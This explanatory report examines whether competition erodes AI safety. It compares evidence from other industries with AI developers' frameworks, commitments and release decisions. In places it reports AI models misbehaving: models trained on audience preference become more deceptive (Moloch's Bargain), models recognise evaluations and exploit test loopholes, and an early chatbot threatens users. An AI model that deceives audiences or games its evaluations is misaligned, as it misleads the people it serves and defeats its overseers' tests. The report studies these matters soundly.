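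Cobben and colleagues tested several changes to the rules, which improved the results by up to 31%. Adding a mediator worked best. But the models in these scenarios had no profits to lose and no past dealings with the other side. Their choices are closer to the advice a manager might get from an AI system than to the decision the manager would then make.

### Training a model to win customers

In the experiments described so far, the players know they are taking a risk. Competition could also make AI less safe without anyone intending it, if developers train their models on whatever wins business and deception helps them win it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for customers, votes and attention.

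The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The training worked like this:

1. A model read a source, such as a product description, and wrote two versions of a message, with its reasoning before each.
2. An audience of 20 simulated people, played by another AI model with 20 different personalities, read both versions, commented on them and chose one.
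3. El and Zou trained the model to produce messages like the one the majority had preferred.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new sources for each task. They had instructed the models throughout to stay truthful.

With text feedback, the trained Qwen model beat its original version in about 57.5% of contests for social media users, 53% of those for voters and 50.5% of those for customers. Llama's figures were 52.4%, 54.9% and 55.9%. El and Zou checked only one of these results with real people, who agreed with the simulated customers and chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

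To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag problems, and human raters checked GPT-4o's accuracy. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
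| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Behavior got worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78.

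The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. More than 95% of Qwen's posts still passed the check for disinformation. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%, even though its posts also became more popular.

Two other headline claims in El and Zou's summary each combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama the 6.3-point gain in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the method that raised misrepresentation by 14% gave a gain of 5.9 points. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

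It is also unclear whether the models won the contests through deception. With the simpler training method, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.4% of pitches, up from 0.9%, but its sales hardly changed. Perhaps training on persuasive writing makes a model embellish whether or not its audience cares.

The experiment is most relevant to how companies tune their products. A developer that trains on what users prefer could make its model less truthful without intending to, and without any manager having to choose between honesty and market share. Rivalry matters less here than the paper's framing suggests, because the two competing messages in training came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more watch cases could train a model the same way.

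The simulated customers also never received what they bought. They read two messages, without the product description, and made a choice. They could not return the watch case, write a bad review or sue, so the experiment leaves out every force that makes firms careful in the market models. It therefore represents the sale of watch cases poorly, though it is a reasonable model of political disinformation, whose readers may never learn that a claim was false.

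## What other industries show about competition, safety and self-regulation

Real customers, unlike the simulated ones in *Moloch's Bargain*, can change supplier after a bad purchase. In some industries, economists have measured how safety changes when firms have more rivals. The results vary by industry, depending largely on who suffers the harm, what buyers can see, whether one firm's accident hurts the other firms, and whether anybody can punish a firm that breaks its promises.

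### Garages that test exhaust fumes

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, to do them. Drivers want their cars to pass. The people who breathe the exhaust would prefer a strict test, but they aren't the station's customers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to find out whether stations with more competitors were more lenient.

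The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee of $11 or $27. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer just before the test. Erasing them also resets the computer's self-checks, which take about 50 miles of driving to complete, so the test counts how many are unfinished. Cars from model years up to 2000 can pass with two unfinished, but newer cars are allowed only one, which makes this kind of cheating much harder.

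Bennett and colleagues found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. Since 93% of cars pass anyway, this means that a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise fail pass instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect.

| Cars or stations | Rise in pass rate for each extra rival nearby |
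|---|---|
| All cars | 0.09 points |
| Model years 1996 to 2000 | 0.25 points |
| Model years 2001 and later | None detectable |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch stations less | None detectable |
| Established stations | 0.07 points |
| Stations open for a year or less | 0.29 points |

Bennett and colleagues say they can't definitively prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. But the effect disappears for cars built from 2001 on, and at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. A general difference between crowded and quiet neighborhoods would not easily explain either finding.

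New stations were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals, but more lenient when they had five or more nearby, probably because they had to win customers quickly and couldn't offer a lower price. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition let at least 39,000 cars across the state pass when they should have failed. The researchers think the effect on the air could equal that of a million extra cars, because the dirtiest cars produce most of the pollution.

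An AI developer is in a similar position when a customer wants a model that refuses fewer requests. The developer loses little by turning away a criminal, whereas a strict garage can lose regular repair customers. The pressure on the developer is greater when a safeguard against criminals also blocks a legitimate security company, which can take a large contract to a more permissive rival. The parallel would be closest if developers could choose and pay the firms that test their models, because a lenient tester would then win business as a lenient garage does.

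Owners of newer cars wanted to pass as much as anyone, but competition did no measurable damage because the test was hard to manipulate. Tests of AI models are more like the tests of older cars, since developers choose many of the tests themselves and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Hospitals that compete for patients

Patients want good treatment, so competition between hospitals for patients ought to improve it. Researchers got a chance to test this in 2006, when England's National Health Service (NHS) began to offer patients who needed planned treatment a choice of at least four hospitals. The government set the price of each treatment and paid hospitals according to how many patients they attracted.

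*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared areas with many hospitals to areas with few, using the records of 433,325 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. It used deaths within 30 days as a sign of a hospital's general quality. Heart-attack patients seldom choose their hospital, so the sickest patients don't raise good hospitals' death rates by seeking them out.

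Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same pace in areas with more and less hospital competition. Afterwards they fell faster in the areas with more competition. The estimates imply that with four equally large hospitals instead of two, the death rate would fall by an extra 0.39 percentage points a year. The average death rate over the whole period was 13.8%. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals in 2003 and 2007 and reached a similar conclusion. When its index of market concentration was 10% lower, the death rate after heart attacks was 2.46% lower, or about a third of a percentage point, and treatment cost no more.

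Other health economists dispute that the reform was responsible. Gravelle, Moscelli and colleagues (2014), in *Patient choice and the effects of hospital market structure on mortality*, followed patients until 2011. At the start, hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates from heart attacks and hip fractures. This disadvantage shrank over the decade, beginning before 2006, and they saw no obvious break when the reform arrived. Part of the apparent benefit of competition may therefore be an earlier harm fading for some other reason.

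Hospitals also don't compete for heart-attack patients, who arrive as emergencies. They do compete for planned operations, which Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*. They estimate that the reform raised emergency readmissions after hip replacements by 0.57 percentage points at a hospital with the average number of rivals, compared with a hospital that had none. The average readmission rate before the reform was 5.72%. Results for knee replacements also got worse, while those for heart bypass surgery didn't change, though Gaynor, Propper and Seiler conclude in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* that the reform saved the lives of bypass patients.

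Moscelli and colleagues suspect that the fixed price explains the difference. By their rough calculation, hospitals lost more money on each hip or knee replacement than on each bypass. A hospital that loses money on every extra patient has little reason to attract more by improving its care.

The earlier NHS market of the 1990s is a closer match for AI because hospitals competed on price as well as quality. Cooper and colleagues describe two studies from that period that found higher heart-attack death rates where competition was stronger. One possible reason is that hospitals moved resources from care that buyers couldn't easily judge to things they could judge, such as shorter waiting times.

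A company choosing an AI model can compare prices, speed and public test scores in an afternoon. It can also learn about common errors quickly, since it may use the model thousands of times a day. Family doctors in the reformed NHS could similarly learn more about hospitals than their patients could, because they referred many people and heard how each had fared. The hospital evidence thus gives some support to the view that competition can reduce the errors customers notice, but not to the view that it can reduce rare or hidden dangers. If competition drew effort away from heart-attack patients, who were at least in the hospital's care, people who aren't an AI company's customers have even less reason to rely on competition to protect them.

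### The Boeing 737 MAX

Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* (2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. In 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its most popular jet. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

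An investigation by the US House of Representatives' Transportation Committee found in September 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the regulator about this test and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

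Part of the pressure came from airlines, which wanted a plane their 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training, so Boeing had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

Airlines, unlike the drivers in New York, did not want the safety problem. They could see how much training they would save, but not how weak the software was. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, and American regulators grounded the plane for 20 months. The prospect of such a loss should have made Boeing careful, as the market models predict, but it deters managers only if they recognize the risk and take it seriously. Managers trying to meet a deadline and avoid giving a discount have an incentive to believe reassurances about safety.

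The 737 MAX is only one case, and people remember it because it went so badly. Airbus faced the same competition, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster, so rivalry can't be the whole explanation. The regulator had also left much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees.

Frontier developers, like Boeing, face a rival's launch date and sell a product whose weaknesses buyers can't inspect. Their advantage is that they can change or withdraw a model on their own servers within hours. But they can't recall a model that others have already downloaded, and withdrawing a model doesn't help if the harm happens all at once.

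### Chemical companies and their shared reputation

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak also damaged the reputations of other chemical companies. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and the industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between companies.

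In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for cutting pollution. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the results, the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

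King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than other companies, and in one analysis members improved more slowly. They had warned that membership could hide careless companies, because it made them look the same as careful ones.

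The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticized how King and Lenox handled this problem and tried to correct for it with data on 2,735 plants up to 2001. They too found no reduction in pollution. In several versions of their analysis, membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution per worker by 7% to 9%.

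The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimates that Responsible Care cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. The economists explain that an accident costs a company money through liability and insurance, and that closer attention from managers can prevent many accidents cheaply. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires expensive new equipment and earns the company little. In the terms used for AI, the program improved private safety but did not change public safety.

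The accident estimate is less certain than the pollution result. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The 69% figure therefore depends on a calculation that members would have had 4.31 without the program, almost four times the rate at other companies.

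A shared reputation gave the chemical companies a reason to start a program, but a much weaker reason to carry it out. Suppose a company could raise the value of the whole industry by $20 million by spending $1 million on cleaner equipment. If 180 companies share the gain equally, the one that pays gets back about $110,000, so each company would like the others to spend the money.

AI has far fewer companies at the frontier. If five developers shared the same $20 million, each would get $4 million, and any one of them would profit from spending the $1 million alone, unless the precaution also caused a costly delay. This incentive depends on whether the public blames all developers for what one of them does. Trout expects the public to do so after a severe accident, but after a smaller one customers might move to another developer.

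### Nuclear operators and a regulator behind them

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The utilities' reputations depended on one another even more than those of the chemical companies did, because another accident anywhere could have closed reactors everywhere. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

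Unlike Responsible Care, INPO sends teams to inspect every plant and gives each plant a grade. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities. At a private meeting with their peers, chief executives learn how their plants compare. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection costs money even if no accident follows.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can also shut a reactor down. King and Lenox wrote that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. In 1987 the NRC shut down the reactors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

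American reactors ran more reliably over the following two decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join such a program at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The case for INPO therefore rests on its history and a plausible mechanism rather than on a measured effect, like the emissions data that count against Responsible Care.

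INPO also had an advantage that the AI industry lacks, because most utilities at the time were local monopolies with regulated prices. A plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to another utility, and engineers could share lessons without helping a competitor. Another common precedent for restraint is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for work with recombinant DNA. Those scientists had few products to sell. Homeland Security News Wire comments that commercial rivals rarely hold back, though scientific rivals may be able to.

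Inspectors also need to know what good practice looks like. A nuclear engineer from another utility could recognize a badly run control room, because the plants worked on similar principles and had years of operating records. AI developers don't yet agree on which tests would show that a powerful model is safe.

The independent reviewers Amodei proposes for AI companies would work inside them and do something like INPO's inspections, but it is less clear what would happen to a developer that ignored them. No American regulator licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, and developers don't depend on a common insurer, although Trout has proposed one. Developers could try to penalize one another, but King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts the penalties an industry can impose on its members.

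## How AI developers have behaved under competition

American developers have mostly decided for themselves how long to test a model before releasing it. Their record up to the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how they use that freedom when rivals are close behind.

### Testing times and late safety reports

The commercial race in chatbots began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had demonstrated a similar system, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard. Microsoft followed a day later with one built on an OpenAI model. Microsoft's chatbot soon threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. In response, the company capped the length of conversations.

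Google's change of course is the closest thing in the record to a before-and-after comparison. Google was slow to release a chatbot until it had a serious rival, then moved quickly with much the same technology. But it also learned from ChatGPT how many people wanted such a product, and a monopolist might have hurried after learning that too. The failures that followed were the kind markets handle fairly well, since everybody could see them and Microsoft limited the damage within days.

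Evidence about how long developers test their models is thinner. The Decoder mentions reports from the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, gives a partial explanation. Advances in training models to reason let OpenAI improve its models more often, so it wanted tests that could keep up. It planned to run automated tests before every major release and to check them with occasional slower, deeper investigations. On this account, a technical advance made more frequent releases possible, but it didn't make them necessary, and competition gives developers a reason to release improvements sooner.

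Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A thorough review may therefore need more time than it did in 2023, though a shorter review isn't always weaker, since automation saves time.

Some AI developers have published safety reports only after releasing the models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August. When a report comes late, outsiders can't use it to object before the model is released, but the delay doesn't show that the company skipped the tests.

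By 2026, concern had shifted to the risks models pose before release. Developers use new models internally, often for weeks, and an AI agent with access to a company's systems can do damage during that time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, reports that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only one of nine companies to disclose this timing, so the others may have done no better.

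### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will require if a model has them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon has reached the "High" level and needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

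The framework makes an exception if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

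OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival model without safeguards would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, and would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. For example, if 100 people want to use AI to attack a water supply, OpenAI's safeguards might stop 90 of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model without safeguards, all 90 can switch to it, and OpenAI's safeguards stop none of the attackers while still inconveniencing honest chemists. This is the replacement argument applied to a company's safeguards instead of the whole company. The argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable or harder to obtain. If 30 of the 90 would give up rather than switch, OpenAI would be removing safeguards that still stopped 30 attackers.

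Even if every developer adopted the exception, it could not reduce all of their safeguards to nothing, because a developer can use it only if it is more careful than a rival and remains so. It would still let the other developers lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. In less dramatic cases, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also considers the risk that other companies' models already create when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

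When OpenAI published the exception, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and also reported that OpenAI had made it voluntary to test for the ability to spread disinformation. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as by banning the use of its products for political campaigning, and did not mention rivals in explaining the change.

As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that commitment. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do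 safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark Semafor quoted, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises some things whatever its rivals do. It will maintain or improve its existing protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and it will publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Three other promises depend on competitors:

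| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads in building a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
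| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table leaves out the case where Anthropic is roughly level with its competitors and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, although it is about the most dangerous one in the race models. It may also be the most likely, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every competitor. If each of four competitors independently had an 80% chance of showing that its measures were strong, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%. Anthropic kept this list of commitments in version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026.

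Competition was only part of the stated reason for the change. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, making it hard to persuade others that a model had crossed a line. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone. It cited a RAND report's finding that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible.

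Even with that last reason, competition is still part of the explanation. Under the old policy, a developer that couldn't build the required safeguards would have stopped. A company without rivals would lose only time by stopping, but Anthropic expected to lose much more, so it changed the policy.

Anthropic also changed the policy before it had to. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a stag hunt, a hunter who announces that he will leave his post if the others leave theirs has not yet abandoned the hunt, but he has made the others a little less sure that he will stay. One reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened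 or abandoned earlier commitments to pause.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Developers have also made promises to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The companies agreed, among other things, to have testers attack their models, to protect the models' weights, and to report publicly on capabilities and risks.

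In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

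A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a promise, though it may still have done so. A company has good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, and Apple had had only five months to act. The scores therefore measure openness more than conduct. The researchers mainly criticize the White House, which set up no way to check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

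The six highest scores in the study belong to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. This is evidence against the simple prediction that competition for the lead makes companies break their word, since the frontier developers should then have scored worst. But these companies also had the most public attention and the largest safety teams, so their scores don't show that competition made them better.

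At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define risks they would consider intolerable, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework by late 2025. The Seoul text makes no exception for developers whose rivals are careless. A developer whose rules now include such an exception could argue that it is only adjusting what it counts as intolerable, but few people would have read the promise that way in 2024.

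*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria to compare the 12 published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure what each company commits to in its framework, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score implies.

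They also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If companies were racing to the top by copying one another's best practices, the median would be close to 54%. The gap is widest in governance (who decides, who can object and who checks), where such a company would score 75% and the median is 20%. The median score for having an executive risk officer is zero. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this, because other industries worked out long ago how to appoint a risk officer or run an internal audit. A risk officer costs little to employ but could delay a release, which could be very expensive.

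### Grades for nine companies

The *AI Safety Index* covers companies' practices as well as their documents. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. It used published material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, choosing their own weights. The overall score is the average across areas, on a scale where A is 4.0 and C is 2.0.

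| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Risk assessment covers the tests that companies run on their current models, and existential safety covers their preparations for systems that might match or exceed human abilities. None of the companies had run a trial measuring how much its flagship model would help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, partly because the developer often pays the outside testers. This creates a conflict of interest like the one at New York's garages, which drivers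 choose and pay.

The grades are expert opinions about mostly public evidence. The institute can't verify the companies' claims, and it admits it can't always tell a secretive company from a careless one. The grades also reflect the institute's own views. On one indicator, a company loses marks for not endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Small changes in grades between editions mean little. When OpenAI fell from C+ to C, for example, the panel had gained a member and the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

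The differences between companies are too large to dismiss in this way, and they show that companies can behave very differently under similar competition. Anthropic and xAI are both American, compete for many of the same customers and face the same rivals, but their scores are two full grades apart.

The three highest grades also went to three of the most capable developers. Armstrong's model predicts this, since a stronger team can be more cautious and still win. A more mundane explanation is that rich companies can hire more safety researchers and have more dangerous models to test. xAI is a reason not to put too much weight on either explanation, because it had the money for a safety team and still dropped from fourth place to seventh.

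The Future of Life Institute says that competition may reward profits over safety, and it hopes the index's comparable grades will push companies toward safety by affecting their reputations. The first results are mixed, since Meta improved its grade while others were giving up their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

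### Practices that spread

Some safety practices have nevertheless spread through the industry without a law requiring them. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Anthropic counts this as a success for the race to the top. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI's own framework supports the claim, even though it also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. Its footnotes say that OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

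Protections against biological weapons spread as well. In May 2025 Anthropic began blocking help with such weapons by using classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Other companies later introduced similar filters. Bengio and colleagues write that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because, after testing, they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

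These filters clearly serve public safety, and some customers find them a nuisance. Developers introduced them anyway, which is more than one would expect from a strict reading of the externality argument. But the filters were inexpensive, and Anthropic says it put its whole package of protections in place alone, at reasonable cost to the business. It doubts it can do the same for the next level. A filter can also run alongside a model that is already on sale, so a developer needn't give up its lead to add one. The promises that companies have withdrawn or made conditional are mainly promises to stop or wait.

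California and the European Union now require large developers to have frameworks of this kind, so developers that updated theirs in 2026 may have been responding to regulators as much as to each other.

### The delay of Mythos

The most important case of a developer holding back a model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to the *AI Safety Index*, it found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model on 7 April 2026 but did not intend to release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave access to selected technology companies so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable.

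At the end of May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made quick progress on safeguards. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with added protections. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that within three days a US government directive forced Anthropic to take the model offline temporarily. So even after the delay, the company and the government disagreed about whether the model was ready.

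The newsletter Tech Trenches, which is highly critical of Anthropic, quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm only the nine weeks between the announcement in April and the release in June. The weeks before April may include testing that any developer would have done, and nobody outside the company can measure the lead.

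Anthropic also had selfish reasons to wait. If criminals had used its newest model to break into banks and hospitals, the company could have faced lawsuits and much harsher treatment from governments. It kept selling other models during the delay and released a new one, Opus 4.8, in May. Tech Trenches reported that, despite the delay, an unauthorized group gained access to the withheld model on the day it was announced.

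Even so, Anthropic held back its best product for at least two months while facing fierce competition, mainly to protect people who weren't its customers. This is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. The delay fits the race models better than it may seem, because Anthropic believed it was ahead, and the policy it had adopted six weeks before the announcement promised a delay in that situation. We can learn little from this case about what Anthropic would do with an equally dangerous model and a rival one week behind.

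### What experts expect

Many specialists think competition is among the most serious risks in AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

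The experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 if organizations and governments carried on as they were, which tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. They put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe at 16.6%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which is a much lower bar. In a second scenario, with practical countermeasures in place, five risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. Competition was no longer one of them, though its estimate still exceeded 5%.

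Saeri and colleagues say that these figures summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. There are other reasons for caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% or more, which few of the participants would probably have accepted if asked directly. (The risks overlap, so the implied figure is lower, but nobody knows by how much.)

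The study also can't settle whether competition makes AI less safe, because it defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. An expert who thought competition improved safety could express that only by giving the item a low score. The answers aren't independent of the theory described earlier, either. Many of the paper's co-authors took part as experts, and the co-authors include Han, who helped build the evolutionary race models, and Trout, who wrote on insurance.

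### How much competition explains

The companies' statements are the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote into their rules that they might do less if their rivals did less, and neither had an obvious interest in saying so. But a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for another reason could also use its rivals as an excuse. Most of the other evidence has a competing explanation too. The faster releases may be due to new training methods, the low scores on model security to secrecy, and the vague frameworks to inexperience.

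There are only a few frontier AI developers and all of them have rivals, so nobody can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would behave alone. The New York emissions study, by contrast, could compare garages that had rivals nearby with garages that had none. Comparing AI developers with one another doesn't reveal the effect of competition, because if competition makes all of them somewhat less careful, the gap between Anthropic and xAI would look the same as it does now.

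The best available test is to watch one company as its lead changes. OpenAI was well ahead with GPT-4 in 2023, and its reviews were reportedly longer then. Anthropic believed it was ahead with Mythos and waited. Both cases fit the prediction that a lead makes a developer more careful, but there are only two, and much else changed at both companies.

Better data would not be hard to collect. Researchers would need to know when each model's training ended, when testing began and when the public gained access, along with the dates of rivals' launches. If testing periods were consistently shorter right after a rival's launch, competition would be the likely cause. Developers announce their release dates but seldom publish when training ended or testing began.

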